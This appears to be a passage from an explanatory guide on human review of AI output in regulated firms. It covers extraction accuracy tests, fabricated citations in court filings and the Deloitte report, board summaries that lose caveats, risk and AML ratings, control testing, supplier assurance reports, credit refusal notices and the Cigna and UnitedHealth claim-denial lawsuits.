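Four tests published in 2026 show how much the results depend on the task. Koniaris and colleagues trained models to identify duties to report to authorities under EU law. Nair and Anish looked for clauses that affect software. Guo and colleagues ran their system alongside analysts at a financial institution for four months. Circi and colleagues extracted details of US state rules on a group of long-lasting chemicals.

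| Test | Material | What the AI missed | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koniaris and colleagues, best model | 263 reporting duties among 788 sentences | 22 duties (8%) | 37 of the 278 sentences it flagged (13%) |
| Nair and Anish | 972 clauses | About 6 relevant clauses, judging by the overall accuracy | 174 clauses that it wrongly marked as relevant |
| Guo and colleagues | 9,847 regulatory updates | An estimated 4% | About 9% of what it flagged |
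| Circi and colleagues | 46 regulations | Few whole regulations | Details, which scored only about 0.7 out of 1 |

A keyword search missed 203 of the 263 reporting duties in the first test, so AI was a large improvement on older software. But a system can find nearly every rule and still get the products, dates or exceptions wrong, as the last row shows. All four tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

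Firms can usually reduce omissions by accepting more false alerts. In a separate test on whole documents, Guo and colleagues estimated that their system missed 2.1 duties per 100 pages. A more sensitive setting reduced this to 0.7 but raised the number of false alerts from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. This is often worthwhile for an obligation register, since an analyst can dismiss a false alert in minutes. The most serious gaps the system missed came mainly from implied duties, chains of cross-references and national variations, so a lawyer's time is best spent on these.

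Lawyers don't provide a perfect standard either. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports tests by the company Vals AI in which lawyers scored 71.1% on extracting data from legal documents and the best AI tool scored 75.1%. On summarising documents, lawyers scored 50.3% and the best tool scored 77.2%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI tools equalled or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in a later test of legal research. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a duty. When Koniaris and colleagues had people check their labels independently, agreement was only moderate, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

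### Invented citations

An invented citation is much easier to find than a missing duty, but the growing number of court filings with fabricated citations shows that people often don't look them up. A reviewer should look up each source and check that it supports the statement and is still in force.

In the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his repeated refusal to verify what he filed, not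 to the use of AI in legal research.

Other cases show that a person who signs a document may not have properly reviewed it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a signed filing that still contained an AI tool's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The lawyer had let other people use his court login to file papers he had not reviewed. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports that the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. A reviewer who receives a document just before the deadline has little time to check it before signing.

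The best-known failure outside the courts was a report by the accounting firm Deloitte. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review an IT system that automates welfare penalties. The report, dated 4 July 2025, contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

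Neither Deloitte nor the department found the errors before publication. A welfare academic noticed them and told a journalist. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, then sent the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day. The firm admitted that it had used AI and repaid more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, as CFO Dive reports. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

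The department maintained that the substance of the report still stood. That may be true, since a conclusion can be right even if a footnote supporting it is false. But a reader who finds one invented source has to wonder which other statements nobody checked, and the client had paid for an independent assurance review.

### What a summary for the board can lose

A board paper can mislead directors even if every sentence is defensible. Suppose the insurer's staff give a model three internal reports and ask it for a one-page summary.

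| The reports | The AI-drafted paper | What the directors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reserves are adequate if repair costs rise by less than 4% a year. | "Claims reserves are adequate." | The caveat, which matters if costs are already rising by 5% |
| Cyber risk is high, and supplier and conduct risk are low. | "Operational risk is moderate overall." | The one rating that calls for action |
| The chief actuary wants £8 million more in reserves, and the finance director disagrees. | "Management has reviewed the reserves and is comfortable with them." | The disagreement they may need to settle |

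Each further summary can remove more of the important caveats. If a department's report, an executive summary and a board paper each keep 90% of the caveats they receive, only about 73% will reach the directors. Directors may then use AI to condense the paper further. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) treats it as a red flag in *AI use by directors and boards* if directors rely on an AI summary without reading the papers.

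The insurer could require short board papers to include the conditions attached to each conclusion, the worst rating in each group, and any disagreement, with the names of those who disagree. This would be better than sending directors all the source reports. AICD's *AI and board reporting* recounts a 2026 judgment in which Justice Michael Lee of Australia's Federal Court complained that board packs had grown into "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of other summaries.

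The people who wrote the original reports should then read the draft. The chief actuary would notice the missing £8 million at once, while a reviewer with only the board paper could read it repeatedly without suspecting an omission.

### Tracing the figures and signing the paper

For every figure in the paper, the drafter should record the source document, its date and any calculation. Someone else should then open the source, repeat the calculation and check what the figure leaves out. A 20% fall in complaints, for example, could be a fall from 50 to 40 in a quarter when the insurer also lost a fifth of its customers.

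A checker can easily stop tracing too early. The statement that four in five suppliers are at low risk agrees with the dashboard and the ratings in the supplier files. The checker finds the mistake in the payroll firm's rating only by comparing that rating with the audit report. Nobody has time to do this for every supplier before each meeting, but the checker could trace the suppliers that matter most and a few others chosen at random.

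The executive responsible for the subject should sign the paper, and the person who traced the figures should sign separately for that work, so that neither leaves the checking to the other. The signatures are also a useful record if the board later relies on the paper for a declaration on internal controls.

In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, considers it prudent for boards to require management to disclose whether it used AI in a report, how it obtained and verified the AI-generated information, and whether it considers that information reliable. A note with only the words "prepared with AI" would omit the last two, which help a director most.

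### How far directors may rely on a paper

The law doesn't expect directors to check everything themselves. In the leading Australian case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the corporate regulator sued directors of the property group Centro who had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on management and the auditors, but the Federal Court held that they had breached their duty of care because they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. The judge said directors do not need "infinite knowledge or ability" but must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information they have.

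In *ASIC v Bekier*, the 2026 judgment in which Justice Lee criticised board packs, the court found in favour of the non-executive directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. It held that they could rely on the chief executive and general counsel to raise serious risks, which neither did. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, some of the relevant information was in the board packs, but in appendices or in understated form. The case differs from *Healey*, where the problem was in accounts that the directors themselves had to approve, because nothing had given the Star directors a reason to distrust management.

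*Bekier* was also the first Australian case to consider AI in the boardroom. The Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) reports that Justice Lee saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board materials. But Sharry, Hanson and colleagues write in *The role of AI in corporate governance* (2026) that AI cannot replace a director's personal duty to exercise independent judgement.

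Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director reasonably relied on information if the information came from, for example, an employee the director reasonably believed to be competent. The director must also have acted in good faith and made an independent assessment. Bell points out that this protection covers information from people, so it may not cover a director who relies directly on an AI tool. If an employee used AI to prepare the paper, the director may need reasonable grounds to believe that the employee is competent at using AI as well as in the subject. An independent assessment is also difficult when nobody can explain how the tool reached its answer.

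Bell gave his views in a lecture, so they do not bind a court. He also mentions the opposing argument that courts may come to expect directors to use AI because it can make them better informed.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, protects directors more strongly. Section 141(e) of its corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully selected experts. However, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". The directors in that case had approved the sale of a company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without seeing any documents about the price. By that reasoning, directors could probably rely on an AI-drafted paper that a competent officer presents as their own, but not if they knew that nobody had checked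 it.

Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, which began with the *Caremark* decision in 1996. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated products from an ice cream maker had killed three people. The court let a claim against the directors proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, argues that directors' oversight extends to the company's use of AI.

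These rules concern directors who ignore a warning or never arrange to receive one. The insurer's directors did neither, so they would probably not be liable under either law, even though the payroll firm's former employees could still log in.

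## Reviewing AI-made risk ratings, control tests and supplier assessments

The mistake that reached the insurer's directors began as a one-word rating, "low". That rating combines several judgements, so a reviewer has to check each one separately and can't compare the rating with a single source, as they could with a quotation.

### What goes into a rating

Organisations commonly score a risk by its likelihood and impact, then consider how far their controls reduce it to work out the remaining risk. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK and writes the governance code for listed companies. Its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) advises boards to consider likelihood, impact and the company's exposure before and after controls.

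Suppose the insurer scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A result of up to 6 is low, 7 to 14 is medium, and 15 or more is high. The model scored the risk that someone steals data through the payroll firm:

| Component | Model's score | Score after reading page 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood without controls | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood with controls | 1 | 2 |
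| Remaining risk (impact × likelihood with controls) | 4, low | 8, medium |

The finding about former employees' log-ins changes one score by one point, which is enough to change the rating. The estimate of likelihood with controls in place depends most on long documents such as audit reports, so a reviewer with little time should start there.

Multiplying the scores can hide a serious risk. A trivial fault that happens every week (5 × 1) and a very unlikely disaster (1 × 5) both score 5, which is low. The FRC suggests that boards ask how well they handle risks with a low probability but a very severe impact. The insurer could require a full review of every supplier with an impact score of 5, whatever its total score.

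### What the reviewer needs to see

The analyst needs the evidence for each score, with page references, and a list of any documents the model did not receive. Each score should also have its own reasons. An analyst can test "likelihood 1, because the auditor found no problems with access", but would struggle to test "the supplier has a strong control environment".

The previous rating matters most when the new one is lower. If a payroll firm was rated "medium" last year because of its access controls and is now rated "low", the model should identify the evidence that those controls have improved. An unchanged rating is less reassuring if the model had last year's file, because the file may have influenced the result. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms, gives the example of an auditor who uploads a prior-year memo containing outdated facts, which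 skews what the AI treats as important.

Finally, the analyst should see what would change the rating, such as "medium if any former employee kept access for more than a week". The analyst then has one fact to look for in 90 pages. This works best if the analyst notes a provisional score before seeing the model's.

### Why a false "low" lasts longer than a false "high"

If the model wrongly rates a supplier "high", the insurer sends a questionnaire, asks for more documents and perhaps delays the contract. The supplier complains, an analyst looks again, and the rating probably comes down within weeks. If the model wrongly rates a supplier "low", the insurer skips the checks that would have exposed the error, as it did with the payroll firm's security questionnaire.

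As a result, the insurer's record of corrections will be misleading. If analysts corrected 20 ratings last year and 18 were too high, managers might conclude that the model is too cautious and adjust it to give fewer high ratings. That would increase the number of false lows, which nobody was counting.

The same problem arises when an AI chooses what people examine. In a hypothetical example from the FRC, a tool scores a company's sales contracts for the risk of accounting errors, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews each contract's classification. The audit firm therefore relies heavily on testing the tool before launch, and tells its auditors to watch for signs that the contracts below the threshold are riskier than expected.

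A wrong high rating can also go uncorrected if the person it affects doesn't know about it. A bank that wrongly suspects a customer of money laundering may close the account, and the law may forbid it to tell the customer that it has reported them, which leaves the customer with little to dispute. So a firm should check some high ratings too, but it needs a separate sample of low ones because almost nothing else will reveal their errors.

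### Money-laundering ratings and closed alerts

Banks must assess how likely each customer is to launder money, and monitor transactions for signs of it. Software raises alerts about unusual activity. An investigator then closes each alert or reports the activity to the authorities.

AI can now do much of this work. Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that the technology to fully automate customer checks already exists, but that banks need to keep at least a minimum level of "human on the loop". A person in that role steps in only when something looks wrong, and so has no reason to open a file marked safe. The arrangement therefore offers little protection against wrongly low ratings unless someone also checks a sample of the files rated low.

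Suppose a bank reviews high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every three years and low-risk customers every five. An investigator will find the mistake within a year if a customer is wrongly rated high-risk, but a customer wrongly rated low-risk could keep that rating for five years.

The bank's software also raises 50,000 alerts a year. An AI closes 40,000 of them and sends 10,000 to investigators, who report 1,000 as suspicious. If 1% of the closed alerts were also suspicious, 99% of the AI's closures would be correct, but it would have missed 400 of the 1,400 suspicious cases, or 29%. If the bank trained a new model on these results, the training data would label those 400 as harmless.

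RegTech Analyst's *How false negatives put AI compliance systems at risk* gives the example of a customer who makes repeated deposits of just under $10,000 to avoid a reporting threshold. A system trained without the wider pattern treats each deposit as safe. A reviewer who looks at one closed alert at a time could make the same mistake, so the bank should give reviewers the customer's history.

Many firms adopt AI to reduce false positives. In a 2021 survey by SAS, which sells anti-money-laundering software, 38% of respondents gave this as their main reason for using AI or machine learning, and 40% gave better investigations and regulatory findings. Reducing false positives saves investigators' time, but a bank can also do it simply by closing more alerts.

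### What banks found when they looked again

The US Department of Justice said in 2018 that U.S. Bank, which used older, rule-based software, had capped its alerts to suit the number of staff available to investigate them. Employees tested transactions just below the alert thresholds and found that 30% to 80% of those they reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank then stopped the tests rather than lower the thresholds. When it later re-examined six months of transactions without these limits, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

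NatWest's experience shows the danger of a wrong downgrade. The bank first rated Fowler Oldfield, a gold and jewellery business, as high risk, then changed the rating to low in 2013. The business had predicted turnover of £15 million a year but deposited about £365 million in total, including some £264 million in cash. Branch staff reported suspicions, to no effect, and the monitoring software recorded some of the cash as cheques, which carry less risk. The FCA prosecuted NatWest, and a court fined it £264.8 million in 2021.

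The published results for AI are more favourable. In 2023 Google Cloud reported that HSBC, which uses its software, had found two to four times as many confirmed suspicious cases while cutting alerts by more than 60%. The new system therefore seems to miss fewer cases than the old one, but the figures cover only cases that someone investigated, so they don't show how many both systems missed.

Supervisors face the same problem when they rate banks. *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (Irwin, 2026), an article by an executive at an identity-checking company, reports that the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will calibrate its risk models with data from about forty European firms. The authority will use those models to choose which firms it supervises directly from 2028. A firm with a falsely low score could avoid the closer scrutiny it needs.

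### Sampling low and downgraded ratings

The invented bank could have investigators re-examine 300 closed alerts chosen at random. If they find nothing suspicious, the bank can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 400 missed cases a year. If they re-examine 1,500 alerts and find nothing suspicious, the limit falls to about 0.2%, or 80 cases a year.

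Downgrades need a separate sample because a general sample will contain so few of them. Suppose the bank has 75,000 low-risk customers, of whom 600 had a higher rating a year ago. A random sample of 300 customers would include only two or three of those 600. The bank could instead review every customer who went from high to low, since someone once had a reason for the high rating. The U.S. Bank results also support taking extra cases from just below the threshold, where errors are likely to be more common.

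The bank can add past cases with known outcomes, which its validators may already use to test models, but these include only the laundering that somebody discovered. (Stout, a consultancy, notes that SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 as the US model risk guidance on 17 April 2026.)

### Whether a control is well designed and works

The payroll firm's rating depended on a judgement about control effectiveness, for which auditors have detailed standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US-listed companies. Its standard on controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the right authority and competence carry it out as intended. It operates effectively if such people carry it out that way.

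Suppose the insurer requires a second person to approve any claim payment above £10,000. If a clerk can split an £18,000 payment into two of £9,000, the control is poorly designed. An AI that tests the approval records could still find that the control worked every time, because the split payments never needed approval.

Auditors often test a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its start to the accounting records and question staff along the way. A model that reads the written procedure may identify that it doesn't forbid splitting payments, but is less likely to identify from it that colleagues share a password on busy days.

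The PCAOB ranks four methods of testing a control's operation by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control independently. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

### Testing every payment instead of a sample

A traditional test might examine 25 of the year's 6,000 large payments. Software can check all of them. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports that audit firms already test full populations of journal entries. At the insurer, an AI finds 90 payments that were made without a valid approval on record. A sample of 25 would have had a 31% chance of including at least one of them.

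A person then investigates. In 72 cases, the clocks in two computer systems disagreed and the approval had in fact come first. In 15, a deputy approved the payment by email while the usual approver was away. In the other three, one clerk both entered and approved the payment. The sample would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those three.

The test of all 6,000 payments leaves three judgements to a person.

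**Is the evidence sufficient?** The file may be incomplete, so someone should compare its total with the bank statements. The PCAOB expects auditors who test controls over electronic information to also test, where applicable, controls over the systems that produce it. An approval record may not show whether the approver looked at the claim. The FRC warns that an AI procedure can cover every item in a population but provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional audit work would.

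Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails. The 15 emailed approvals may be acceptable if the deputy had the authority to give them, but a person has to follow up the exceptions before dismissing them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has approved amendments to audit standards that specify auditors' responsibilities when a detailed test identifies items for further investigation.

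**How severe is the weakness?** Under the PCAOB standard, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail and on how large the resulting error could be. The insurer lost nothing on the three payments that one clerk approved, which went to genuine claimants and totalled £41,000, but the weakness could still be serious if the system lets the clerk approve payments of up to £250,000. The reviewer would then need to know whether another control, such as a monthly reconciliation by someone else, would detect a false payment in time.

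An AI can also judge each control correctly but misjudge their combined effect. The FRC describes a tool that assesses controls one by one and combines the results, but has no instruction to look for shared weaknesses, so it may overstate how well the controls work as a whole. For example, if the same manager approves the insurer's payments and reconciles the bank account, both controls fail when that manager is careless or dishonest.

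Under the PCAOB standard, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. The insurer could therefore let an AI open an investigation into a control on its own, but require a person to approve any conclusion that the control is effective.

### Provision 29 and the board's declaration

A conclusion that a control is effective can now appear in a UK listed company's annual report. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board should declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date and describe any that were not. The provision applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, and a company that departs from it must explain why. If the insurer is listed and its year ends on 31 December, its first declaration will cover its controls as at 31 December 2026.

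Each board decides which controls are material. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* estimates that most companies have identified 30 to 50, and that some, particularly in finance, have more. Material controls may include controls over AI. If the insurer relies on its analysts' review to manage a major supplier risk, that review could be a material control, and the board would then need evidence that it catches errors.

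Nobody outside the company has to test these material controls for the declaration, though the board can choose to pay for outside assurance. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the auditor's opinion on the accounts does not cover the declaration. The auditor only reads the declaration and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit.

This makes the insurer's own review more important. Suppose an AI tests 40 material controls and concludes that all are effective. If each conclusion has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. According to the FRC, the board cannot rely solely on the company's built-in monitoring and should use other sources such as internal audit. An internal auditor could repeat the tests on the few controls whose failure would do the most damage, even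 if the AI passed them.

The declaration is about a single date, and an AI that tests the whole year may not take that into account. If the insurer blocked clerks from approving their own payments in October, the control could be effective on 31 December despite the failures in March. A person has to decide whether two or three months of records are enough to show that the fix works. The FRC doesn't expect companies to report a failure that they corrected before the balance sheet date, unless it has already become public. But its guidance says management should tell the board about significant problems even after fixing them.

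### Reading a supplier's assurance report

An assurance report contains an independent auditor's opinion on a supplier's controls. One common kind is the SOC 2 report. A type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. An AI summary that contains only "SOC 2 report received" omits the report's type.

The payroll firm's 90-page report is a type 2. Besides the finding on page 61, it contains several details that a summary could easily lose:

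| What to check | What the AI summary says | What the report says | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The report covers the payroll service." | It covers the main system but not the mobile app that the insurer's staff use. | Compares the report's system description with the contract |
| Period | "Controls were effective in 2025." | The auditor tested January to September 2025. The contract renews in April 2026. | Asks for evidence about the six months since |
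| Exceptions | Nothing about former employees | 6 of 25 still had access after a month. The firm says it has since fixed this. | Reads every exception and asks for proof of the fix |
| Subcontractors | "Data is hosted securely." | The auditor did not test the cloud company that stores the data. | Obtains that company's own report |
| Customer's duties | Nothing | The controls assume that customers report their own staff changes promptly. | Checks whether the insurer does this |

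The auditor can give a favourable overall opinion despite the exception, so the analyst should look beyond it. The sample suggests that about 24% of former employees kept their access, but it covered only 25 people, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The firm says it has fixed the problem, but this is unconfirmed until someone tests the fix.

Suppose the analyst corrects the rating to "medium" and the payroll firm receives the questionnaire. The firm answers "yes" when asked whether it removes access within 24 hours of an employee leaving, but the auditor's test contradicts this. A model that scores only the questionnaire might lower the risk rating again. A questionnaire is a way of asking staff, which is the weakest form of evidence on the PCAOB's list, so the insurer should have the model compare each answer with the assurance report and send any conflict to the analyst.

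Rating suppliers one at a time can also hide their dependence on the same subcontractor. If 30 of the insurer's low-risk suppliers store their data with the same cloud company, one failure there could interrupt all 30. Someone needs to review the subcontractors of all the suppliers together, and an AI can help compile that list.

### What the EU's resilience law leaves with the firm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to be able to withstand and recover from technology failures, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. If the insurer had an Irish subsidiary that used the payroll firm's online system, the subsidiary would probably have to manage that contract under DORA.

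Article 28 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*, makes a financial firm that buys technology services "fully responsible" at all times for complying with the Act and with financial services law. The firm may pay an outside company to verify its compliance with the rules on technology risk, but it remains responsible for the result. The same applies if it uses an AI tool to read assurance reports. If the subsidiary buys the tool as an online service, it will probably have to assess the tool's supplier too.

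The Act makes the firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, but does not name an approver for each supplier decision. The subsidiary could assign them like this:

| Decision | What the Act asks of the firm | What AI can prepare | Named approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Assess the risks and the supplier's suitability before signing, and decide whether the service supports a critical or important function | A draft rating, with evidence and gaps | The manager who will depend on the service, plus the head of risk if the function is critical |
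| Renewal | Keep managing the risk and maintain a register of technology contracts | A list of changes since the last approval | The same people, after an analyst has checked the evidence |
| Exit | For critical or important functions, have a tested plan for leaving without disrupting the business | A list of data, connections and alternative suppliers | A senior executive who can pay for the move and accept the disruption |

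Renewal is the easiest of these decisions to miss, because many contracts renew automatically unless someone objects, so the supplier keeps the work even if nobody has opened its latest report. The subsidiary could require a named manager to approve the renewal and set a reminder several months before the notice deadline, which would leave time to investigate a finding like the one on page 61.

An exit needs approval because leaving a supplier also carries risk. If an AI changes the payroll firm's rating to "high" and the contract team cancels at once, the subsidiary may be unable to pay its staff that month. The executive has to compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving, and may decide to keep the firm for six months while it removes the old log-ins and the subsidiary prepares a replacement.

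## Reviewing decisions that reach customers

Unlike the payroll firm's rating, a decision about a customer affects someone who may challenge it. The balance between the firm's own review and the customer's challenge differs across four common kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | What the AI produces | Where a person enters | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A score, a proposed refusal and the reasons for it | Before the refusal, often only in borderline cases | Correct wrong data, ask the lender to reconsider or apply again |
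| Health claim | A sign that the treatment doesn't fit the diagnosis, or a forecast of how long care should last | Before a denial, where the law or the policy requires a clinician | Appeal to the insurer, then usually to an outside reviewer |
| Complaint | A draft decision, an amount and a letter | Before the letter goes out | Take the complaint to an ombudsman |
| Chatbot answer | A reply within seconds | When the chatbot hands over, or in a later check | Ask for a person, complain or claim for a loss |

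### The true reason for a credit refusal

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A statement that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, whose examples of useful reasons include a recent change of job and too much existing debt.

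The reasons given to the customer must also be the ones that led to the decision. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and its model gives an applicant 570. Compared with a typical successful applicant, she loses 40 points for high card balances, 25 for a recent change of job and 5 for her income. A clerk confirms the refusal and selects "insufficient income" because it comes first in a menu. The applicant takes on extra shifts, applies again with 575 points and is refused. If the clerk had selected the card balances, the applicant could have paid them off and reached 610.

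In complex models the factors interact, so explanation software can only estimate the effect of each one. A reviewer can test the estimate by changing one input and running the model again. If the notice lists card balances as a reason but setting them to zero hardly changes the score, that reason is probably wrong.

A clerk may refuse an application that the model approved, for example because a payslip looks altered. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons given must come from the stage at which the application failed, so a notice listing the model's factors would be false. The clerk therefore has to record the actual reason at the time, and a clerk who can't state one probably hasn't considered the application.

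The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to an archived post by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. A reason such as "high card balances" can be enough. The Act doesn't give applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal, so the stated reason may be the most useful help they get.

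### The CFPB's current position

In May 2022 the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons when they deny credit, even if they use complex algorithms. According to another CFPB document, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot avoid this duty by choosing a model that its own staff don't understand.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. *National Mortgage Professional* reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the regulator issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. The article may have the wrong year, because the circular's number and content closely resemble those of Circular 2022-03. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

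The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule guts the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending law and weakens protection for people whom lenders discourage from applying. It also objects to new limits on special credit programmes for underserved groups. These changes are separate from the duty to give reasons. But if the regulator looks for discrimination less often, a lender's own reviewers become a more important check.

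### Cigna's bulk denials

Health insurers often pay only for care that is medically necessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna were rejecting claims on medical grounds without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*).

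The system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. Patients sued, alleging that it let doctors deny mismatched claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. They allege that doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each request would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same two months.

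Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also says that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even after a denial.

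In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. The health plan promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors approved or denied the claims. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejects a reading of the plan that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also doubted that a doctor could oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds. The ruling depends on who made the decision, so it matters little whether PxDx counts as AI.

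The judge assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, but has not found that they are. He also held that three patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx, since Cigna's evidence showed it had not used PxDx on their bills. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the remaining patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027.

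### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns its nH Predict tool, which forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with government funding, mainly for older people.

Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lawsuit alleges that an AI tool overrode doctors' judgement and that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who didn't follow it.

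InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the goal applied only to the average, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have to cut about a week in total from other patients' stays. Staff could still depart from the forecast under such a goal, but they would have a strong reason not to.

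UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's Payer Issues that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict helps to plan recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies any liability and nearly all the allegations, and notes that the court has not certified a class.

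The court dismissed several claims in February 2025 but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. According to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* in Becker's Payer Issues, the judge focused on whether the company had kept its contractual promises. Insurers in both cases therefore face claims over what they told customers about who would decide.

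In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, about the company's internal AI review board, and about the pay and performance reviews of care coordinators and medical directors, but she refused to order it to produce the source code. The personnel records may reveal more about the human review than the code could, because they could show whether UnitedHealth penalised staff for disagreeing with nH Predict's forecast.

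### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

California already had a law under which no individual other than a competent licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna relied on it, but its wording covers individuals and doesn't mention software. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses software directly. Under SB 1120:

- An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.
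- A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.
- A tool that helps with the review must use information about the individual patient and may not rely solely on data about a group.

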